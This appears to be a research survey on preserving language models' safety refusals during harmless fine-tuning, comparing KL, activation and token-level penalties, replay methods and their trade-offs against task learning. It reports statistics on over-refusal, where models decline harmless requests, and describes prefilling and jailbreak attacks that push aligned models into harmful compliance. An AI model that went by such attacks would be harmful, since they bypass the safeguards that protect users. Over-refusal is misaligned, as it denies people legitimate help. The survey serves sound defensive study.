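| KL penalty | Replies in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
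| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Full for the first pass, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |

A constant penalty kept only about 30% of the gain in maths. Applying the penalty only during the first pass kept about 90%, and the model produced hardly any more French. Unlike the operator task, this task improved a skill the model already partly had, so the aligned model's predictions interfered less with learning.

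The French did not return during two further passes without any penalty, which is surprising given what Soligo and colleagues found. The experiments differ in model, trait and training length, any of which could matter. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to study misalignment but couldn't reliably induce it through subliminal learning, so their evidence covers preferences and style, not safety. Nobody has shown that refusals persist after a decaying penalty reaches zero.

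### Does KL on the new task predict forgetting?

The best argument for measuring KL on task prompts comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicts how much of its old abilities a model loses. If this held for refusals, a developer could preserve them without using any harmful prompts.

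The paper's cleanest evidence comes from a small network that learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Across many runs with different methods and learning rates, the paper compares possible predictors of how much the network forgot about clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that each predictor explained.

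| Change between original and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weights, squared and scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activations, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, absolute distance | 0.34 |

Change in the model's outputs on the new task predicted forgetting much better than change in its weights or activations, even though the Fisher information came from the old task. A further test suggests that smaller changes in output cause less forgetting. Many different labels counted as correct on the digit task, and when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the original model, it forgot less than with any other method they tried.

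For language models, R² was 0.71. The tests of the models' old abilities covered general knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding, but not refusals of harmful requests.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) did include two safety datasets among the abilities it tracked, and found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27. Higher KL did not always mean more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on general-knowledge questions, training on its own filtered answers gave a KL of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks, while training on a larger model's answers gave a KL of 48 and a loss of 28.9 points.

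Pooling different tasks accounts for some of the weakness of the correlation between KL and forgetting. On an arithmetic puzzle, KL reached 1,255 with no more forgetting than on tasks where it stayed below 50. KL values therefore aren't comparable across tasks, and a λ that works for short answers may be far too strong or too weak for long ones. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs for each combination of model and task.

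Both research groups found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, and they attribute this to training on the model's own current outputs. Such training reweights answers the model already had a reasonable chance of producing, so it tends to find solutions close to the original model. Chen and colleagues removed the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning and found that the balance between learning and forgetting barely changed, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions, so the penalty was not the reason for the difference. A penalty may still help in supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers come from outside and pull the model much farther from the original.

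### Penalties on activations

A developer can also compare the two models' activations. LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop fine-tuned models from losing concepts they had learned, adds

λ · ‖x_θ − x_θ0‖²

where x joins together the activations at several layers and every token position. Kaczér and colleagues used every fifth layer to save memory, and computed the penalty on the training examples.

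Learning without forgetting (LwF) originally penalised changes in a network's old predictions on the new task's inputs, so it needed no old data. The version that Alssum and colleagues tested on refusals instead applies a squared-distance penalty to the last hidden state h, the vector from which the model computes its next-token scores.

The scores are W · h, where W is the model's output matrix. If W stays fixed, keeping h the same keeps the predictions the same. The two kinds of penalty still weigh changes differently. For a small change Δh,

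KL ≈ ½ · Δhᵀ Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W Δh

where p is the vector of next-token probabilities. KL counts only the parts of Δh that shift probability between tokens. The squared distance counts every part equally, including parts with no effect on the next token. It is therefore more likely to hold back harmless changes.

Squared distance also rises sooner than KL divergence when a firm refusal starts to weaken. Suppose again that a single score z decides between refusing and complying, and that the aligned model refuses with probability 0.999, so z = 6.91. If fine-tuning halves z, the model still refuses 96.9% of the time. KL(aligned‖new) is then only 4% of what it would be at z = 0, while the squared distance is 25% of what it would be there. A penalty on activations could therefore keep z higher than a KL penalty would, but only if the developer measures it on prompts where the model refuses.

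In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, LDIFS had almost no effect on safety or learning. Broad misalignment after legal training stayed between 25.3% and 26.9% for every λ from 0.01 to 1, compared with 25.3% without a penalty, and the model learned the redefined operators equally well. The penalty was therefore probably too weak to test the idea. The printed formula sums squared differences over thousands of numbers for every token, which at λ = 1 would normally overwhelm the task loss. But the code may divide by the number of entries, in which case useful values of λ could be far above 1.

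Which prompts and features the penalty covers may matter more than how strong it is. Peng and colleagues' CWAC includes an activation penalty on features linked to refusal, and this penalty substantially lowered the attack success rate even without the weight constraint.

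## Protecting the first words of a reply and the words of refusal

The output penalties described so far treat every token of a reply alike, but a refusal depends heavily on how it starts. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI's harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. If harmless fine-tuning does most of its damage in the first few tokens, a penalty could protect them and leave the rest of each reply free to change. The 2024 paper's method protects tokens based on their position in the reply, while two methods from 2026 protect words that refusals tend to contain.

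### Shallow safety alignment

The 2024 paper calls safety alignment shallow when it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. It measured the KL divergence between aligned Llama-2 and Gemma models and their unaligned base models at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Even a base model with no safety training will usually complete a refusal if its reply is made to start with one. Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A prefilling attack does the reverse, starting the model's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The aligned Llama-2 model then produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens, and in 57.0% when given 40.

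Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model safe behaviour beyond the first words of a reply. People who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result. Under its assumptions about how the base model continues a given opening, both supervised training and preference training change the predictions for early tokens but leave later ones close to the base model's.

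### What harmless data does to the opening

An aligned model has also learned fixed openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Task data usually skip these and start with the answer, so the aligned model gives the first token of a training answer a low probability, and the gradient there is large. The 2024 paper measured gradients on two harmless datasets, SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations) and SQL Create Context (questions turned into database queries), and found that in both they were much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones.

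Most of the damage also came early. Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps on SAMSum, and to 25.5% by the end of a run of more than 600 steps. On the SQL data, the ASR was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. The paper suggests that the large early steps overshoot and disrupt refusals as well as the cheerful openings. This hypothesis is plausible because the model computes the first word of either a database query or a refusal at the last token of its input.

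Cao and colleagues found signs of early damage at that position in newer models. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had fallen to about half its original size after 25 of 200 steps. Harmful compliance had risen by 9 of an eventual 22 points by then, so a smaller share of the rise came early than in the Llama-2 runs. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to safety, also lost accuracy there, though its decline tracked refusals less closely, so fine-tuning seems to disturb this position in general.

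A fine-tuned model may still be close to refusing. Guo and colleagues tracked the scores of refusal words and compliant words at the first position of the reply, through the layers of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 model. The scores of the refusal words still rose in the later layers, but those of the compliant words rose more.

### Constrained fine-tuning

The 2024 paper's remedy changes the task loss so that each token counts for less once the model has moved a certain distance on it. Let

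Δ_t = log π_aligned(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)

where y_t is token t of the training answer and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Δ_t starts at zero and becomes negative as the model learns the token. The loss at that position is

(2/β_t) · log(1 + e^(β_t · Δ_t))

The constant β_t sets the strength of the constraint, much as λ does for a penalty, but it can differ by position. For small β_t, the loss is approximately Δ_t plus a constant, so training is close to ordinary fine-tuning. For large β_t, the loss approaches 2 · max(Δ_t, 0), which is zero for any token at least as probable as it was in the aligned model, so raising that token's probability further doesn't reduce the loss.

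The gradient shows what happens in between. It equals the ordinary gradient for that token multiplied by

w_t = 2σ(β_t · Δ_t), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose β_t = 2 and the token's log-probability has risen by 1, so the token is 2.7 times as likely as before. Then w_t = 2σ(−2) = 0.24, and the token's contribution to the gradient is about a quarter of its usual size.

| Rise in log-probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
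|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.005 |

The weight never becomes negative, so this loss can only stop pushing a token further, whereas a true penalty pulls it back once it has drifted too far. The paper's proof that a large β matches the aligned model's whole distribution assumes that every possible next token appears in the data with some probability. Most datasets give only one answer per prompt, in which case a large β mainly slows learning.

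The experiments used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The task score for SAMSum and SQL is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the score for GSM8K is accuracy.

| Model | Data | ASR, standard | ASR, constrained | Task score, standard | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
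| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQL | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SAMSum | 2.0% | 2.4% | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | SQL | 2.8% | 2.4% | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | GSM8K | 2.9% | 1.7% | 63.3 | 63.6 |

On Llama-2, the method prevented most of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on SAMSum and SQL, with little loss of task performance. On maths, it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and prevented only about four harmful replies out of 330. Gemma's attack success rate was 1.8% before training and hardly rose under standard fine-tuning, so the method had little room to reduce it.

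### The warmup did much of the work

The constrained runs also used warmup, the gradual rise in learning rate over the first ten steps mentioned earlier, and the standard runs did not. An appendix to the paper separates the two changes for Llama-2:

| Data | Standard | Standard with warmup | Constrained | Constrained with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
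| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On SAMSum, warmup alone brought the ASR down to 3.8%, while the constraint alone did almost nothing. On SQL, either one was enough. Standard training with warmup also kept its full task scores, at 51.9, 99.1 and 41.6. The paper attributes the safety gain mostly to its loss. This is right for deliberately harmful training data, where warmup alone left the ASR at 89.4% and the constraint with warmup cut it to 4.6%. With harmless data, warmup alone gave nearly all the benefit, and it requires changing only one optimiser setting.

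This fits the evidence on early damage. On its first step, Adam moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the weight's gradient. Warmup makes the early steps smaller, while the model is losing its original ways of starting a reply.

Results from the paper's other settings support the same conclusion. With β = 0.1 on every token, which is close to ordinary training, the ASR was 3.9% on SAMSum and 3.3% on SQL. With β = 2 on every token, the model stayed safe but its maths accuracy fell to 2.1%, so limiting the strong constraint to a few positions matters.

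In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran constrained fine-tuning as a baseline on the same Llama-2 model and saw much less benefit from it. Their own method protects the first words of the reply by changing the training data. It adds a fixed phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", to the start of every training answer and states in the prompt that the answer will begin that way. The model can then predict the first tokens easily, so they produce small gradients. The test prompts are unchanged.

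| Method | SAMSum: ASR, direct | ASR, jailbreak | ROUGE-1 | GSM8K: ASR, direct | ASR, jailbreak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.6% | 9.7% | 25.1 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 26.7 |
| Standard | 30.9% | 69.4% | 52.7 | 3.3% | 53.0% | 42.9 |
| Constrained | 30.3% | 63.9% | 50.1 | 1.2% | 49.7% | 35.6 |
| Fixed opening | 3.3% | 43.3% | 51.7 | 0.6% | 37.6% | 40.8 |

The constrained run on SAMSum closely resembles the earlier run without warmup, and a missing warmup would explain the disagreement. The fixed opening worked much better on direct requests, which is good evidence that the first tokens matter. Liu and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions had moved on harmful prompts. Their method reduced the KL divergence over the first four tokens, but the divergence over the next four was similar to that of the other methods.

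### PACT

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose tokens by content. Their method, PACT, first has the aligned model answer a set of harmful requests. It then runs both the aligned model and its base model on those answers and, at each position, subtracts the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary from the aligned model's. A token's score, d(v), is this difference averaged over all positions and requests. The 50 highest-scoring tokens become the safety tokens.

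For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten tokens are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Many of these are ordinary words that task answers also need. When Wang and colleagues raised the scores of all 50 tokens during generation, the attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Banning the 50 tokens raised it only from 33.5% to 41.5%, and banning random tokens had almost no effect. So these tokens are enough to produce refusals, but the model can often answer safely without them.

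During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty restricted to the safety tokens:

λ · average over positions of Σ_v r(v) · log(r(v)/q(v))

Here q is the new model's distribution over the 50 tokens. The reference r is the aligned model's distribution over the same tokens, with each probability multiplied by d(v) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Tokens with high scores therefore get more weight. The penalty uses the user's own training examples, and λ was 3.

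If q is also rescaled to add up to 1, as the description suggests, the penalty can miss a fall in the safety tokens' total probability. Suppose the aligned model starts a reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Such" 5% of the time, and fine-tuning reduces these to 1.8% and 0.1%. "I" is still 18 times as likely as "Such", so if these were the only safety tokens, the penalty would be the same before and after, even though the refusal has nearly vanished. In runs with harmful data, however, the safety tokens' scores stayed closer to the aligned model's than under standard training, so either the code also restrains their total probability or the penalty restrains it indirectly.

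To stop harmful training prompts from contaminating the reference, PACT also blends in a second reference, the aligned model's predictions when it sees the reply but not the prompt. The blend fades later in the reply, so PACT still depends partly on position. At early positions, the prompt-free reference gets a share between 27% and 73% under the blending formula, so it affects harmless examples as well.

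Nearly all the PACT experiments mix harmful examples into the training data. The one harmless comparison trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AG News, with three sets of harmful test requests:

| Method | Accuracy | StrongREJECT ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 83.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Standard | 90.9% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Constrained | 90.2% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 7.5% |
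| Safe LoRA | 89.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| AsFT | 91.3% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| PACT | 88.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

Standard fine-tuning did no clear damage. PACT's scores are the lowest or tied for lowest, but they differ from those of standard training by only a few replies, and PACT lost 2.3 points of accuracy.

The runs with 10% harmful data do compare PACT with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the HarmBench ASR only from 73.0% to 69.0%, weighting those tokens by d(v) lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the prompt-free reference lowered it to 10.5%. The largest reduction, from the prompt-free reference, may not carry over to harmless data, which has no harmful prompts to contaminate the reference. In another run with harmful data, training with PACT took 60% longer than standard fine-tuning and used 82% more memory.

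### Safety token regularization

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a simpler penalty. Safety token regularization (STR) takes words from typical refusals, namely "I", "cannot" and "can't", and keeps their logits close to the aligned model's at every position of the training examples:

λ · average over positions of Σ_k (f_θ,k − f_θ0,k)²

where f_θ,k is the logit of safety token k. Most of the experiments protect a single word.

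If the output matrix is frozen, the logit of "I" depends on only one direction of the last hidden state, so STR is an activation penalty along that direction. The probability of "I" can still fall if its logit stays the same while the logit of "Sure" rises above it.

STR has much better evidence than PACT does on harmless data. Bach and Tran used LoRA to train two chat models on Alpaca for one pass, then counted harmful replies with a safety classifier. SaLoRA is a version of LoRA designed to preserve safety.

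| Method | Llama-2 (7B), rank 16 | Llama-3 (8B), rank 16 | Llama-2, rank 32 | Llama-3, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| LoRA | 23.7% | 13.8% | 31.7% | 14.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 6.7% |
| SaLoRA | 3.5% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| STR, "I" | 2.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| STR, "cannot" | 3.4% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

STR impaired task learning only slightly. In a separate comparison, applying STR to "I" with λ = 1 lowered the attack success rate from 16.7% to 2.9% and raised the loss on held-out Alpaca examples from 0.79 to 0.80. With λ = 2, the attack success rate was 0.6% and the loss was 0.81. Each training step took 34% longer than with plain LoRA.

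STR also seemed to improve learning on a commonsense dataset, averaging 67.5% at rank 32 compared with 50.8% for plain LoRA. But LoRA had scored 66.8% at rank 16, so the rank 32 run had probably become unstable, and a lower learning rate might also have fixed it. Standard training on this dataset left the ASR at just 0.19%, so the dataset can't show whether STR preserves refusals.

Randomly chosen tokens also improved safety, which is the result that fits the method's rationale least. Bach and Tran suggest that preserving any token-level information from the original model may help, but say the mechanism is uncertain. Anchoring the hidden state in almost any direction, at every position, could slow drift in general. STR's results are therefore good evidence that a penalty on a few logits can improve safety with little computation, but weaker evidence that those logits need to be for words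 of refusal.

### Form and judgment

One objection to all these methods is that they preserve the wording of a refusal but not the judgment behind it. A model could still tend to say "I cannot" but be easily persuaded to comply, or behave badly in situations where refusing isn't the right response.

The opening of a reply affects much of what follows, as the base models showed, but how much depends on the model. Guo and colleagues added a refusal-style opening, "I'm sorry", to the replies of two versions of Llama-3.1 that harmless fine-tuning had damaged. In the version whose extra safety training had used 10,000 examples, the ASR fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In the version with only 256 examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so about a third of the replies apologised and then complied.

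PACT held up better in a harsher test, in which Wang and colleagues added training examples that placed a fixed refusal before content that could still turn harmful. PACT's attack success rate on HarmBench was 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for similar examples without the refusal and 95.0% for standard training.

Results on jailbreak prompts give the objection more support. In Liu and colleagues' maths runs, the fixed opening kept the attack success rate on direct requests at the aligned model's 0.6%, but the rate on jailbreak prompts rose from 9.7% to 37.6%. Testing only direct requests would have missed this loss of safety.

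A penalty that keeps a model close to a shallowly aligned original also can't be expected to deepen its alignment. The 2024 paper tried to fix this before fine-tuning, by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With five harmful tokens prefilled, the ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, without warmup or the constraint, the new model's ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model fine-tuned the same way, with no loss in ROUGE-1. The extra safety training on 256 harmful requests could account for some of this improvement. But Guo and colleagues' model trained with 256 ordinary refusals was no more robust than the original, so training the model to recover partway through a harmful answer probably mattered.

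Other models may not decide in their opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The model's aligned and unaligned versions differ throughout the assessment, especially near the token that states the decision. A constraint on the first five tokens would miss most of these differences. Cao and colleagues' conclusions about behaviour likewise exclude models that reason before answering.

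Some aligned behaviour does not involve refusal. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied how accurately models identify when it is appropriate to share a user's personal information. Fine-tuning on empathetic conversations or customer support lowered accuracy on a privacy test by 19% to 20% of its original value. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests responses to openly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Fine-tuning on maths had almost no effect on privacy.

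In a controlled experiment, Goel and colleagues traced the problem to training examples in which the assistant used emails and files without asking. Training on 3,000 such office tasks lowered accuracy on the privacy test by an average of 70.2%. When the assistant in the same tasks asked for permission first, accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. A leaked detail can appear in the middle of an otherwise helpful message, where a constraint on the first five tokens doesn't apply and the word "cannot" may never appear. A KL penalty over whole replies could cover such cases, but only if its prompts included situations where the model has private information to protect.

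## Safety kept against task learning lost

Each value of λ produces a different model, with its own attack success rate (ASR) and task score. Plotting ASR against task score for many values of λ gives a trade-off curve, which runs from standard fine-tuning at λ = 0 towards the aligned model as λ grows. The full curve describes a method, but most papers publish only one point on it.

### Reading a trade-off curve

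For the equal penalty in the two-weight example, the task loss was [λ/(1 + λ)]² and the safety loss was 5.05/(1 + λ)². Eliminating λ gives the whole curve:

safety loss = 5.05 · (1 − √(task loss))²

It falls steeply at first and then flattens.

Few studies have measured the curve of safety against task learning. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report one for a KL penalty in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt that made it malicious, had it generate number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the model on those sequences. Without the penalty, the copy gave misaligned answers about 30% of the time. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the rate was 26.3% and accuracy on the number task fell by 0.7 points. With λ = 5, the rate was 3.6% and accuracy fell by 12.3 points.

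Suppose method A gives a safer model and method B a more accurate one. We can't tell from these two results which method is better, because a smaller penalty weight λ might have made A as accurate as B while keeping it safer than B. One result per method is enough only if one model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Otherwise, we need to train models at enough values of λ to match the methods on one measure and compare them on the other.

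Liu and colleagues compared their own penalty with a KL penalty. Theirs tracks how far the model has moved towards the malicious trait, and is zero while that movement stays within a narrow band. It lowered the misaligned rate to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy, whereas reaching that rate with KL reduced accuracy by about 12 points. The rate varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 5.3 points), and the developer has to know in advance which trait to track. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same kind of penalty reduced accuracy by about four points in runs that targeted a fondness for particular animals.

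A value of λ that works on one task may give a very different trade-off between safety and learning on another. *AsFT* recommends any λ from 0.1 to 10, because accuracy started to drop only above 10. Yet two later groups found that the method prevented much of the learning on maths problems. They may have used different settings, but learning maths probably also requires a larger change to the model than learning to sort news stories. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SafeGrad, found that above a safety weight of 10, safety hardly improved while task accuracy kept falling.

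### Continual-learning methods on one aligned model

Alssum and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on harmless data. They aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B with 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned the aligned model with LoRA at rank 8, for three passes, on one of three tasks: 5,000 school maths problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python coding tasks.

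The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI), with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The task scores are the shares of 500 maths problems solved, 1,000 sentences labelled correctly, and HumanEval coding problems solved.

| Method | Safety data used | Maths: ASR | Maths: score | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: score | Code: ASR | Code: score |
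|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | to compute importances | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| LwF | none | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| DER | replayed | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | replayed | 0.9% | 22.6 | 1.6% | 95.4 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| Refresh | replayed | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.2% | 87.3 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
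| MagMax | none | 16.0% | 22.8 | 2.2% | 90.4 | 9.3% | 14.6 |

Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses the user's own prompts, while dark experience replay (DER) uses stored safety prompts. Refresh also replays safety examples, but takes a small "unlearning" step before each update. MagMax, a merging method, compares how far safety training and task training moved each weight and keeps the larger change.

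DER was safer than LwF on maths, code and sentiment. It scored higher on maths and the same on code, and on sentiment it got one more sentence in 1,000 wrong. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) scored 3.4 points higher than LwF on maths but was far less safe, so neither was clearly better on that task.

Alssum and colleagues recommend DER overall, partly because it also performed well when they mixed harmful examples into the training data. On harmless data alone, A-GEM looks at least as good. It matched the standard run's score on two tasks and lost 2.2 points on the third, and its attack success rate never exceeded 1.6%.

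### Why a ratio is a poor summary

Each result can be reduced to one number, the ASR points removed for each task point lost. On maths, EWC reduced ASR by 21.2 points and accuracy by 1.0 point, a ratio of 21. LwF's ratio was 14 and DER's was 23. On code, EWC's ratio was only 3, while LwF's was 23 and DER's was 26.

The ratio doesn't measure how unsafe the model remains. EWC beats LwF on maths by this measure, even though the EWC model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The ratio also depends on very small differences in the task score. EWC lost one point on maths, which is five problems out of 500, so five more wrong answers would have halved its ratio. On code, DER and standard fine-tuning differ by only three of HumanEval's 164 problems, and A-GEM's ratio is infinite because it lost nothing.

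Even with perfect measurements, the ratio would depend mostly on the choice of λ. In the two-weight example, the equal penalty removes 25 units of safety loss for each unit of task loss at λ = 0.5, but only 7 at λ = 5. EWC with the correct importances removes 12 at λ = 1. The ratio ranks the equal penalty at λ = 0.5 above EWC, although EWC has the better trade-off curve. When each penalty's λ is set to give a task loss of 0.111, EWC leaves a safety loss of 1.45 and the equal penalty leaves 2.24.

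### Was the comparison fair?

Alssum and colleagues do not report the penalty strengths they used or how they chose them. Their table shows only one point on each method's trade-off curve between safety and task learning, and a different penalty strength might improve EWC or LwF considerably. They also kept the training settings fixed, but other work has found that careful optimiser settings alone can prevent much of the loss of safety.

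The methods also had different access to safety data. DER, A-GEM and Refresh used safety examples throughout fine-tuning, 250 for maths and sentiment and 500 for code. These came from the dataset originally used to align the model, which is close to ideal for replay. EWC used safety data only before fine-tuning, and LwF used none. LwF's low ASR is therefore more impressive than its place in the table suggests, and it is the most relevant result for someone who has downloaded a model without its alignment data.

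However, some of the LwF figures look doubtful. When 10% of the training data was harmful, LwF's ASR and task score on maths and sentiment, and its ASR on code, matched those on harmless data to the last printed digit. Raising the harmful share to 20% then lifted the maths ASR from 2.7% to 55.6%. Separate training runs on harmless and 10% harmful data are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one set of results may have ended up in both tables.

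The paper also omits the aligned model's task scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether LwF's 20.4 on maths reflects most of the possible learning or very little of it.

LwF did less well on other models. With Mistral-7B trained on maths, it lowered the ASR from 83.7% to 12.5%, but accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.6%. DER lowered the ASR to 7.1% and kept accuracy at 48.2%. With Gemma-2B, LwF had an ASR of 11.1% and an accuracy of 28.2%. DER had an ASR of 4.0% and an accuracy of 32.6%, slightly above the 30.4% from standard fine-tuning. These runs may have included harmful examples, since the paper mixes in 10% by default. LwF's loss of accuracy on Mistral would be unsurprising if its penalty strength was the same for every model, because the squared distance between activations depends on how large a model's activations are.

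Results also vary with the random seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning run with three seeds, the rates of harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points and in one case by 26. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between 66.0% and 0.5%, but the order of the methods below 3% could easily change in a second run.

### Over-refusal

A model can get a low ASR by refusing too many requests. Over-refusal tests count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model declines. Alssum and colleagues averaged the results of three such tests. After maths training, the standard model refused 1.3% of the requests, LwF 3.0%, DER 14.4% and Lisa, the method with alternating stages, 18.0%. These rates come from runs with 10% harmful data, so they may not hold for harmless fine-tuning.

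The paper suggests that replaying safety data made DER and Lisa too cautious. DER may instead have only preserved the aligned model's behaviour, if that model already refused about 14% of these requests. The paper doesn't give the aligned model's refusal rate.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two explanations, using only harmless task data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in a row: code completion, summaries of German news and science questions. To each task's 5,000 examples they added the same 500 safety examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss was

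L_task + β · (cross-entropy on the stored replies) + α · (squared distance from the aligned model's logits on those replies)

Ordinary replay sets β = 1 and α = 0, DER sets β = 0 and α = 1, and DER++ uses both terms. The table shows averages over three task orders. The two over-refusal tests are XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-Hard.

| Model | Method | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
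|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Aligned model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B | DER | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B | DER++ | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Aligned model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
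| Llama-3-8B | DER | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | DER++ | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

DER kept both models close to where they started. It preserved Llama's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but Llama also still refused nearly three quarters of the hard harmless ones. Mistral had complied with half of the harmful requests at the start, so DER could preserve only a weak safety standard. Replay made both models refuse much more than they had at the start. A smaller check on Gemma-2-9B showed the same contrast between DER and replay.

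Neither replay nor DER noticeably reduced task learning. Mistral's code score rose from 9.8 before training to 54.1 with standard fine-tuning, 53.2 with replay and 53.9 with DER. Llama's corresponding scores were 7.3, 52.8, 53.4 and 53.9. This is good evidence that an output penalty on safety prompts can prevent most of the damage from harmless data while barely affecting task learning. But the study used a single value of α, 500 safety examples and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

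The mix of stored examples also affects the tradeoff. When the share of harmless requests was 50% instead of 30%, DER++ on Mistral had a refusal rate 11 to 15 percentage points lower on OR-Bench-Hard and an attack success rate 1 to 6 points higher in the two task orders tested.

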